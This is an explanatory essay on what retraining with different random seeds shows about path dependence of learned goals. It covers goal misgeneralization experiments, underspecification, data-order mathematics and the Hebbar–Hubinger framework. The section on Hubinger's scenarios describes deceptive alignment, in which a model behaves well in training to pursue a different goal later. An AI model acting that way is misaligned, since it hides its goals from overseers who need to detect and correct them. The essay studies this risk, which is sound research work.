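# What seed variation can and cannot reveal about path dependence of learned goals

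## Seeds, training runs and path dependence

Path dependence, in machine learning, is the sensitivity of a trained model's behaviour to the details and course of training. Two models can perform equally well on everything their developers trained them to do and still act differently in a new situation. Researchers who study the goals of AI systems want to know how much of that difference comes from the route each model took through training. If much of it does, a developer might steer a model by inspecting it early and correcting it. But early corrections may not last if the result depends mostly on the data and the general tendencies of the training method. Much of the evidence comes from training the same network again with different random numbers and checking whether the new model pursues the same goal.

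### What a seed changes

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. The connections between units have numerical strengths, called weights, which are learned rather than set by hand. Training starts with random weights and runs examples through the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. Each adjustment is small and uses one batch of examples, so a training run contains many of them. Large general-purpose models are first pretrained on an enormous and varied body of data, then fine-tuned on narrower sets of examples, and often trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

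Training software sets the initial weights at random, then shuffles the data at random. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The recipe is everything else the developer chooses: the network's architecture, the data, the training stages and their order, the rewards, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment). Run-to-run variation is the difference between models trained with the same recipe but different seeds.

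In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs for each of five sizes of a public language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They kept the hyperparameters, code and data the same and changed only the seeds for the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. The seed changed more than the order of the sequences, because the software shuffled whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. Each seed therefore produced sequences that no other run saw. What "the same data in a different order" means depends on how the software shuffles and packs the data.

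The initial weights and the data order are nearly interchangeable as sources of variation, at least in a model's average error. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment on a language model with 300 million weights, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two were independent sources of noise whose effects added up, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the pattern fits the idea that any small disturbance is enough to make runs diverge. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence of this sensitivity. Extremely small perturbations during an initial chaotic phase reliably made otherwise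 identical runs diverge, and the effect faded quickly as training went on.

All of this concerns supervised training, in which the examples and the right answers exist before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, an agent generates its own training data by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, so the quality of the data depends on what the agent has already learned. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two sources of variation between agents to nature and nurture. Nature is the random initial network, and nurture is the stream of experience, which differs because environments contain chance and agents choose different actions. An agent that starts with a slightly different network acts slightly differently at first, so it encounters different situations and learns different things from them.

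Starting reinforcement learning runs from the same point does little to make their results similar. For each of its tasks, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) used ten combinations of initial network and initial experience, and launched two runs from each that shared no other randomness. The results of the paired runs were almost uncorrelated. Variation between seeds can also be larger than the effect being studied. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives with three seeds each. Its measure of behavioural dependence changed sign with the seed under one objective (+0.046, −0.070 and +0.110) and stayed positive under the other (+0.080, +0.110 and +0.063). When two reinforcement learning seeds give different results, the two agents have, in a fairly literal sense, trained on different data, which is not true of two supervised runs.

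A new seed does not change the recipe in either kind of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that swapping the order of two training stages can significantly change which objects an agent prefers. Running more seeds on a single ordering could not have revealed this.

### Learned goals and underspecification

A learned goal is what a trained system competently pursues, as shown by its behaviour in situations where candidate goals would lead to different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) treats a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. It does not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it.

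Their running example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that is rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The agent does not know the order in advance, but a partner bot does, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, steering skilfully past obstacles and collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe those rewards. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the intended one. It happened here despite a correct reward throughout. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure because the agent was not competently pursuing any goal.

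During training, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" led to the same path, so success in training could not show which goal the agent had learned. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one a run reaches depends on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on inductive biases, which are a training method's tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. This condition is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found that changing only the seed could produce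 predictors that relied on different shortcuts.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the same condition exact for reinforcement learning. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal, R, is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal, R′, is to reach the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. Such a maze never provides a training signal against heading for the corner. Distinguishing mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere, do provide one, but they have to be common enough. Suppose they make up a share α of training, returns lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing maze, and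 so at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can accept that policy. The theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy is possible, but how often training would produce one depends on inductive bias.

Comparing seeds is therefore informative about goals only when the test separates the candidate goals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on 270 small language-model-style networks that classified strings of parentheses. In the training data, a network could succeed by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they nested properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on data like its training data. On strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, the networks fell into clusters, most of them following one rule or the other. The researchers trained each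 of 18 recipes with 15 seed combinations (five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order), and the recipe limited which rules the seeds could produce. Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on hyperparameters and seed, while networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Someone who trained only one-layer networks, with any number of seeds, would not have discovered that deeper networks could learn the nesting rule.

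### Hubinger's two scenarios

Underspecification is most troubling in deceptive alignment, where a model has a goal other than the intended one and behaves well in training because doing so will help it reach that goal later. During training, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a model with the intended goal. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that only the inductive biases of training can determine which of the two models it produces, and that because nobody understands these biases well, one should work through two scenarios.

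With high path dependence, different runs can converge on very different models, and predicting the outcome requires reasoning about which structures form first and what each makes easy to build next. Hubinger's evidence for this was largely variation between runs. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data generalised quite differently, and some reinforcement learning setups succeed on some runs and fail on others. With low path dependence, similar training processes end in essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. For this scenario, Hubinger cited "grokking", in which a network performs poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. Hubinger also cited work showing that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds particular solutions about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping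 those that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and treated the two scenarios as ends of a continuum. In both scenarios, all runs come to behave alike on the training data, and the dispute is about how they behave on other data.

The argument about deception differs between the two scenarios. If the path matters, the outcome depends on what happens first. A model begins with crude proxies for what its trainers want. If training perfects those proxies before the model understands that it is in training, deception would not improve performance further, and the model stays aligned. If the model understands first, a small change is enough to improve performance by turning the proxies into long-term goals, which the model then pursues by behaving as its trainers want. Hubinger thought the second sequence much more likely. If the path does not matter, the argument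 rests on a comparison of the finished algorithms. A deceptive model is simple to specify, because almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to deceive, but it is slower to run, because it must work out each time that it should behave as its trainers want. Hubinger expected simplicity to outweigh speed, and so expected deception by default in both scenarios.

The remedy depends on whether structure learned early in training persists. If it does, developers can examine a model before it is capable of deceiving them and correct its proxy goals then. The same check is weak evidence about the final model if late training overwrites that structure. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that if training will always reach the kind of model it most favours, enough training makes the path irrelevant, but that otherwise the order in which training builds models can have a lasting influence.

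### Eight properties and one measurement

A fuller account followed in the same year. Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), use the term for how strongly a model's behaviour responds to the particulars of its training and to the dynamics of learning. When it is high, small changes to training can greatly alter how the final model generalises. They then take the idea apart into eight properties:

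- A. Variance across runs: how much the final models differ, in behaviour and in internal workings, when only the seed changes.
- B. Sensitivity to small changes in the setup: whether two laboratories with the same broad approach and different implementation details would get similar models.
- C. Distinct clusters: whether models that differ fall into a few separate types or lie along a spectrum.
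- D. Stability of clusters: whether a model enters one type early and returns to it after a small nudge.
- E. Predictive power of the half-trained model: if an agent ends up with the wrong proxy half the time, whether one could tell midway which way a given run will go.
- F. Sensitivity to early interventions, such as a little human feedback near the start.
- G. Survival of circuits: whether the groups of connections that perform some computation early in training persist, or later ones replace them.
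- H. A closed-form inductive bias: whether one can tell which of two solutions training will favour by inspecting the solutions, without retracing the order in which things are learned. A yes here counts towards low path dependence.

Repeated seeds directly measure only item A on the list. They also provide some evidence about C, because a large enough set of runs will show whether the results cluster, but only among the outcomes that one training recipe makes likely. Studying B and F requires changing the training procedure. Studying D requires perturbing a run partway through, and studying E and G requires checkpoints saved during training. H is as much a theoretical question as an experimental one.

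We can infer the other properties from A only if they are correlated. Hebbar and Hubinger say the properties could vary separately, and that they group them because they "hypothesize without proof" a correlation, perhaps a general factor of path dependence. They also leave open whether consistency between runs goes with inconsistency over time, as a single scale from low to high would require. In his earlier talk, Hubinger allowed for a case that does not fit such a scale, in which every run ends in the same place and that place is also predictable from early training. Comparing seeds would then show no variation, but inspecting the model early in training would still be useful.

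Readers of the post understood path dependence in different ways. One offered to bet that current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another took the bet, replying that nearly all seeds could lead to one outcome while a simple nudge led to a different one. A third expected the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from models that influence their own training data, as in reinforcement learning. If so, the degree of path dependence would vary with the kind of training.

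These disagreements concern two inferences from seed experiments. The first is that if different seeds produce the same learned goal, the course of training did not matter, so path dependence is low. This assumes that the random choices a seed controls are a fair sample of the ways training could have gone differently. The second is that if different seeds produce different goals, the course of training determined which goal was learned, so path dependence is high. This assumes that the difference is real, that it is a difference in goals, and that it arose during training.

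## The view that seed variation measures path dependence

An ideal test of whether the course of training decides which goal a model learns would repeat the same training with different incidental details. Changing the seed does almost exactly that. The training recipe stays the same, so any difference between the finished models has to come from the random choices. These choices ought not to matter, since developers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, as they do with data and rewards. If two seeds produce models with different goals, the recipe did not determine which goal the model would learn.

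In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger took the differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT as a sign that something in the training dynamics was highly path dependent. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* asks whether the goals of more capable models, or their tendency to deceive, would also vary from run to run.

Varying the seed also has practical advantages. In other tests of path dependence, the experimenter must decide what to change and by how much, and a sceptic can reply that the change was large enough to count as a new recipe. A new seed is not open to that objection. Varying the seed also takes little compute when the networks are small. Li and colleagues needed about 25 GPU hours (hours of work by one of the processors that train neural networks) for all their parentheses networks. When training takes so little compute, researchers can train hundreds of copies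 and look at the whole distribution of outcomes.

### The replicability argument

The commenter under Hebbar and Hubinger's post who offered to bet against path dependence accepted the test and expected it to come out the other way, because "replicability already gives us a ton of bits on the question". A bit is a unit of evidence, and each one doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. The comment does not give the arithmetic, but it is easy to supply. Suppose that a recipe either always produces the same goal or produces one of two goals with equal probability. Under the first hypothesis, *n* runs are certain to agree. Under the second, they all agree with probability 2^(1−*n*). Ten runs that agree therefore favour the first hypothesis by 512 to 1, which is nine bits. Researchers retrain standard models all the time, and if the results keep matching, the bits add up quickly. (They add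 up much more slowly against a goal that appears in one run in a thousand.)

Another commenter gave the example of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Language models of many sizes form them abruptly, at around the same point in training. If a structure appears this consistently across runs, the random details of each run seem to have little influence on it.

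The commenter who offered the bet granted that a small deliberate nudge could very probably still change a run's outcome. But the commenter did not count this as path dependence if the route makes almost no difference to the outcome among the runs that a recipe normally produces. Under that definition, varying the seed measures path dependence almost by construction, because it samples exactly those runs.

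The argument is sound, but its scope depends on what has replicated. Researchers usually compare models' loss or their scores on a standard test. Another commenter in the same thread proposed that path dependence is low for loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours and internal representations. Experiments on language models had already found a similar difference.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

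In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. They performed consistently on new examples like those used in training. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

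The second test was designed to expose shortcuts. A model can do well on the training data by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The assumption fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Across all pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

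The copies performed similarly on some types of sentence. When the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and the second had the senators helping the managers, no copy got more than 4% right. Fine-tuning reliably taught the shortcut for these passives, but whether it did so for swapped subjects depended on the seed. A researcher who tested only one type would have drawn a conclusion that did not hold for the other.

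McCoy and colleagues think the likely cause is what D'Amour and colleagues later called underspecification. Researchers had seen such variation before in small networks on artificial tasks. In one experiment they cite, most of 5,000 recurrent networks failed to combine what they had learned in new ways, but a few succeeded. Researchers had deliberately left certain kinds of example out of those earlier training sets, whereas the BERT copies trained on a natural-language dataset that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

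D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a model so simple that one can follow it by hand. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infections *I* grows according to

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (β − 1/*D*) *I*,

where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long an infection lasts. The early data reveal only the difference β − 1/*D*. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with infections lasting 5 days gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with infections lasting 10 days. A fitting procedure that starts from some guess for *D* will stop at whichever matching pair it reaches, and different starting guesses lead to different pairs. These pairs fit the past equally well, but their forecasts of the epidemic's peak can differ by orders of magnitude. Nothing in the data favours one over another, so the starting point decides.

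The same paper made retraining with new seeds a general procedure. The researchers train several copies, confirm that they score almost equally on ordinary test data, and then compare them on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary score misses. They also check that the differences are systematic, since models that make random errors will disagree a little on any test.

Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. That spread was still larger than randomly distributed errors would produce (*p* = 0.002), which was not true of the spread on ordinary photographs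 (*p* = 0.203). Some copies were therefore better than others at recognizing objects in unusual settings, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict which ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated BERT's pretraining, which the 2019 experiment had not done. They pretrained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times. On one task, judging how similar two sentences are, all 100 models did about equally well. But the correlation between a model's association of occupations with women and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The pretraining seed had an effect of its own, as McCoy and colleagues had conjectured it might. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the gap between the best and worst of the five pretrained copies was wider than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training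 data.

For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress-test result as applying only to the trained model that was tested, and comparing architectures or training methods only across several seeds. They call their procedure a conservative indicator because a few seeds produce only some of the models that a training recipe could produce. Variation among those few models is therefore stronger evidence than the same variation found in a wider search.

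However, none of these models pursues anything. A classifier that relies on shared words has learned a shortcut, which can hardly be called a goal. To show that varying seeds can test learned goals, we need evidence from agents that act.

### A thousand maze agents

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. It started from a 2022 result by Di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent reliably went for the gem, as if it had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

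Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the original set-up. The software shrank each image before the agent received it, and this erased lines about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

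The first hundred agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds, each with its own seed. The researchers then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, which held a yellow gem and a line of another colour. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took, because a change of goal is only interesting if the agent can still navigate. Trained agents took about 4 steps, compared with about 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object also stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

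When the line was red, most agents remained competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several showed no preference. When the line was green, many agents went for the line and others for the yellow gem. Nearly all of them navigated well, so the seed had changed what a competent agent pursued.

This happens because the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids, and an agent can learn to find it using either one. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the red grid detects only the gem and goes to it. An agent that relies on the green grid detects both and goes to the line. With a red line, their choices are reversed. Both kinds of agent do equally well in training, and which kind a run produces is arbitrary.

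Further tests support this account. The textures in the original mazes were unevenly distributed over the three colours, which could explain why red and green lines had given such different results. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference. If the colour channel explains the choice of gem or line, an agent's preference for green over red lines should predict whether it prefers a yellow gem to a red line. It did, accounting for 56% of the variation in the second preference (*R*² = 0.56).

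That is a substantial share, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected more. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, as if it had learned something about shape as well. Another result contradicts the simple account. The researchers trained a further hundred agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one colour channel carries information, and expected them all to generalise alike. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

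These agents have different learned goals under the behavioural definition, because the candidate goals lead to different objects and agents trained with the same recipe competently reach different ones. This holds even if the agents differ only in perception, since each may be heading for whatever is bright in the channel it responds to most. That possibility does mean that "colour or shape?" was the wrong question to ask about them.

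The experiment does not isolate the effect of initialization, because the seed set the training mazes as well as the initial weights. Agents with different seeds learned from different levels, which is more like drawing new data than reshuffling the same data. The black backgrounds rule out one possible effect of this, that an agent relied on green because its mazes happened to contain a lot of red texture. The agents still divided, but the experiment cannot show how much of the division came from the initial weights, the layout of the mazes, or the different experience each agent then gathered.

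Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for unusual agents. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels and so allows more ways of solving the task, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement whenever both lines had a single-channel colour, which looks more like a loss of competence than an unusual goal.

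The researchers found these cases by searching thousands of measurements for oddities, and a search that large will turn up some that arise by chance. They consider one agent's circular preferences (cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan) almost certainly a statistical artefact. Agent-439's behaviour is harder to dismiss because, with 1,000 mazes per test, chance moves a measured preference by only a percentage point or two, far too little to create a strong one. A developer who had trained ten agents, or even a hundred, would probably never have seen this behaviour.

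### Initial weights and data order apart

The experiment on parentheses networks has a control that the maze experiment lacks. Li and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. Every network trained on the same 200,000 strings five times, so a new shuffle changed only the order of the examples. To compare the two influences, they looked at three seeds of each kind for every recipe and measured how much accuracy varied on the strings that distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule.

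The two had comparable effects. In a plurality of cases, accuracy changed by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest differences exceeded 90 points. On these strings, a network that follows the counting rule perfectly scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule perfectly scores 100%, so a 90-point difference is almost the full gap between the two rules.

The result for data order is perhaps the best evidence for path dependence that seed variation can provide. When two networks start with the same weights and see the same examples in a different order, only their paths through training can differ. If they differ only in their initial weights, one might attribute the difference in outcome to the starting point rather than the path.

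How much the seed mattered also depended on the training recipe. With weight decay, a common setting that keeps a network's weights small, all 60 one-layer networks learned the counting rule. Without it, 18 of 30 judged the distinguishing strings by their first symbol alone, and the other 12 counted. A commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* had suggested that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not, and someone agreed in a reply, adding that developers could use the difference. An experiment with seeds measures the path dependence of one recipe, and changing a single hyperparameter can change the result.

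Researchers now apply the same test to much larger models, with far fewer runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with versions fine-tuned to write secure code. Two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. Three others did so on only one seed.

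Two runs are too few to show that the character of those three models depended on the seed. All three shifted in the same direction on both seeds, and the seeds differed only in whether the shift was statistically significant. For Llama-3.1-70B, the shifts were 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale. A tendency to give harmful answers is also not quite a learned goal, in the sense of something a model competently pursues. The maze agents and the parentheses networks are much smaller, but they give stronger evidence because there are hundreds of them and the tests clearly distinguish the possible outcomes.

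A positive result of that quality is informative even from a toy problem. Two competent agents trained with the same recipe that reliably head for different objects are enough to refute the claim that the recipe fixes what an agent will pursue, and the maze experiment has many such pairs. Showing that a recipe does fix what an agent will pursue is much harder, as the commenter who expected training processes to differ also pointed out, because one would have to establish that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

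## The view that agreement across seeds can hide path dependence

According to the replicability argument, if ten copies of a model all pursue the same goal, their agreement is evidence that the course of training did not matter. The commenter who took the other side of the 2022 bet thought this inference was wrong, because a simple nudge early in training could still change the outcome. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this, since changing the seed does not provide that kind of nudge.

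### A nudge that seeds do not supply

The commenter's example, given under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, is a two-layer network, 500 units wide, that classifies toy data on a demonstration website. The site draws the network's decision boundary, the line where its answer switches between classes. Training with an L1 regularizer, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values that pushes many of them to zero, produces a different boundary from ordinary training. The commenter applied the penalty for about 100 steps and then switched it off. The network kept the boundary it had at that point for at least 5,000 more steps, even though its data and loss were now the same as in ordinary training.

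The commenter chose this setting because it seemed the most favourable to path independence. The data were simple, the network was much wider than the task required, and each training step used the gradient over the full dataset.

The comment does not explain why the boundary persists, but the structure of such networks suggests a reason. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, and the gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activity. If the penalty has shrunk the outgoing weight and the activity to almost nothing, both gradients are tiny, and the unit barely recovers after the penalty is removed.

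The commenter also gave an example in which all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the usual end state. Finding the rare outcome by changing the seed would take about 10^15 runs. Selecting it takes log₂(10^15) ≈ 50 bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of possibilities. The commenter thought simple nudges could easily supply those 50 bits.

An intervention can be easy to describe and still have a result that chance would almost never produce. Suppose a random weight has a one in ten chance of starting close to zero. The chance that fifteen independent weights all start close to zero is then one in 10^15. But a developer can shrink hundreds of weights at once by changing a single setting to turn on an L1 penalty.

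The 50-bit figure is illustrative, and the comment does not report how often random starts reach the unusual boundary. The example shows that a brief early change can outlast its cause, but it covers only one small classifier observed for 5,000 steps, and a learned goal might not respond the same way.

The commenter who had offered the bet replied that the two of them agreed about how training works and disagreed only about whether such deliberate steering should count as path dependence.

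It is reasonable to reserve "path dependence" for the runs that a recipe normally produces, but Hebbar and Hubinger use the term more broadly, since their eight properties include sensitivity to early interventions. The narrower use also depends on what counts as a normal run. A developer who always follows the same procedure may have no reason to care about an L1 penalty that nobody would apply. But developers do choose the order of training stages, when to introduce human feedback and which penalties to use, and laboratories choose differently. A result that would change with those choices depends on the path in a way that matters in practice, even if it never changes with the seed. This is systematic path dependence, which is dependence on features of training shared by every seed of a recipe.

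In a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda offered induction heads as evidence against path dependence. He added, as an anecdote, that the time at which the heads form is very sensitive to the exact positional embeddings, the part of a language model that encodes where each word stands in a text. If so, the timing is consistent across seeds but still depends on a design choice.

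### Variation within and between recipes

The disagreement becomes easier to assess as a statement about variance. Let *Y* equal 1 if a trained model pursues the intended goal and 0 if it does not, and let *C* be the recipe. The law of total variance splits the variation in *Y* into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *C*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *C*]).

E[Var(*Y* | *C*)] is the variance among seeds of the same recipe, averaged over recipes. Var(E[*Y* | *C*]) is the variance between recipes in how often the intended goal appears. An experiment that trains many seeds of one recipe *c* estimates Var(*Y* | *C* = *c*), which is one of the variances being averaged. It cannot estimate the variance between recipes, however many seeds it uses.

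Suppose a developer is choosing between two curricula that present the same data in different, deliberately chosen orders. The intended goal appears in 98% of runs under one curriculum and in 5% under the other. If each curriculum is equally likely to be chosen, the intended goal appears in 51.5% of all runs, and the total variance is 0.515 × 0.485 ≈ 0.250. The variance between curricula is ((0.98 − 0.05)/2)² ≈ 0.216, or about 87% of the total. The remaining 0.034 is variance among seeds within each curriculum.

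If a researcher trains ten seeds of the 98% curriculum, the probability that all ten pursue the intended goal is 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82. Under the other curriculum, the probability that all ten pursue an unintended goal is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. If all ten seeds agreed, the researcher would probably report that the outcome does not depend on the course of training, even though the choice of curriculum almost entirely determines it. Training one model under each curriculum would be more informative, because there is about a 93% chance that only one of the two would pursue the intended goal.

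Ten agreeing runs supply nine bits of evidence, but only about the recipe they share. They don't count against the hypothesis that another recipe would reliably produce a different goal, because the ten runs would agree under that hypothesis too.

Replication by other laboratories is better evidence than replication across seeds alone, because independent teams rarely match every detail of the training recipe. Their results therefore also reflect some variation in the recipe. This evidence is more informative when the recipes differ more, and laboratories that copy one another's methods test only a narrow range of them.

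The variance between recipes also depends on how much weight each recipe gets. Someone who makes the counter-reply counts only the runs of a single established procedure, which gives that procedure all the weight and makes the variance between recipes zero by definition. If developers in the example instead used the 5% curriculum one time in a hundred, the difference between curricula would still account for about 30% of the total variance, because the variation among seeds of the usual curriculum is so small.

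The numbers in this example are invented, and the formula is true by definition. To find out whether real recipes differ this much, researchers have changed curricula and midtraining directly.

### Why shuffling is a weak test of order

One objection is that many seeds shuffle the training data, so if order mattered, one might expect different shuffles to reveal it.

David Johnston raised a more basic objection in the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which is that the order of the training data should not matter at all. Hubinger's account of high path dependence, as Johnston read it, assumes that each training step changes behaviour in the direction that locally reduces the loss over all the training data, and that training does not move a model between states with equal loss. Johnston argued that if both assumptions hold and the data are fixed, every fragment of data leads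 to the same sequence of updates. Reordering the data would then not change the model's behaviour, although using different data could change it greatly. He therefore doubted that the assumptions gave any path dependence.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but ordinary training does not satisfy them. Each step reduces the loss on one batch, starting from weights that earlier batches have already changed, so the order of the batches has an effect.

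A short calculation gives the size of the effect for two batches, A and B. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and η the size of each step. For each batch, the gradient *g* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the Hessian *H* is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Both are evaluated at θ₀. A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − η*g*_A. At that new point the gradient for B is no longer *g*_B but approximately *g*_B − η*H*_B *g*_A. Taking the step on B therefore gives

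θ_AB = θ₀ − η(*g*_A + *g*_B) + η²*H*_B *g*_A + O(η³),

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³. In the opposite order the result is

θ_BA = θ₀ − η(*g*_A + *g*_B) + η²*H*_A *g*_B + O(η³).

The terms proportional to η are the same, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other:

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B) + O(η³).

The expression in parentheses is called a Lie bracket, and it measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. If A and B have the same loss function, it is zero. Johnston's assumption amounts to that case, because under it every step reduces the same loss over all the data.

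Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this formula for sufficiently small steps and smooth losses, and uses it to predict which of two data sources a language model should train on first. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, had used the bracket to study the order of training domains, including in the pretraining of a bilingual language model. Sweeney multiplies the bracket by the gradient of the loss on a target task, and the sign of the result indicates which order should give the lower loss on that task. In tests that used the same batches in both orders, with one step per source, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time for instruction tuning and 98.9% for training on preferences between answers. With 20 steps per source, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%.

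This decline is expected, since the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the starting point. The main language-model experiments also updated only parts of the final layer, about 1% to 2% of the weights. Even so, they show that reordering the same data has a predictable effect in real language models.

According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), the order of the training data makes no difference to the final solution if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A neural network's loss is not convex, so two orders can lead into different basins, regions from which further training leads to different solutions. The paper also cites earlier work in which each ordering of the same data had its own implicit regularizer, an effect that favours some solutions over others without being written into the loss.

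A random shuffle, however, produces very little of the effect that a deliberate ordering can have. Suppose there are *n* identical batches from source A and *n* identical batches from source B. To second order in η, each pair of batches contributes the Hessian of the later batch multiplied by the gradient of the earlier one. Pairs from the same source contribute the same amount in any order. The other *n*² pairs have one batch from each source, and each contributes *H*_B *g*_A if A comes first or *H*_A *g*_B if B does.

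If all the A batches come first, all *n*² pairs push in one direction. If all the B batches come first, they all push in the other. A shuffle puts A first in about half of the pairs, and the pushes nearly cancel. Let *U* be the number of pairs in which A comes first. The final weights then differ from the midpoint between the two fully blocked orders by

η²(*U* − *n*²/2)(*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B).

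For a fully blocked order, the factor *U* − *n*²/2 has size *n*²/2. For a random shuffle it averages zero, with a standard deviation of *n*√((2*n* + 1)/12), a standard result about randomly ordered lists. Dividing this by *n*²/2 gives the typical effect of a shuffle as a share of the fully blocked effect:

√((2*n* + 1)/3) / *n*.

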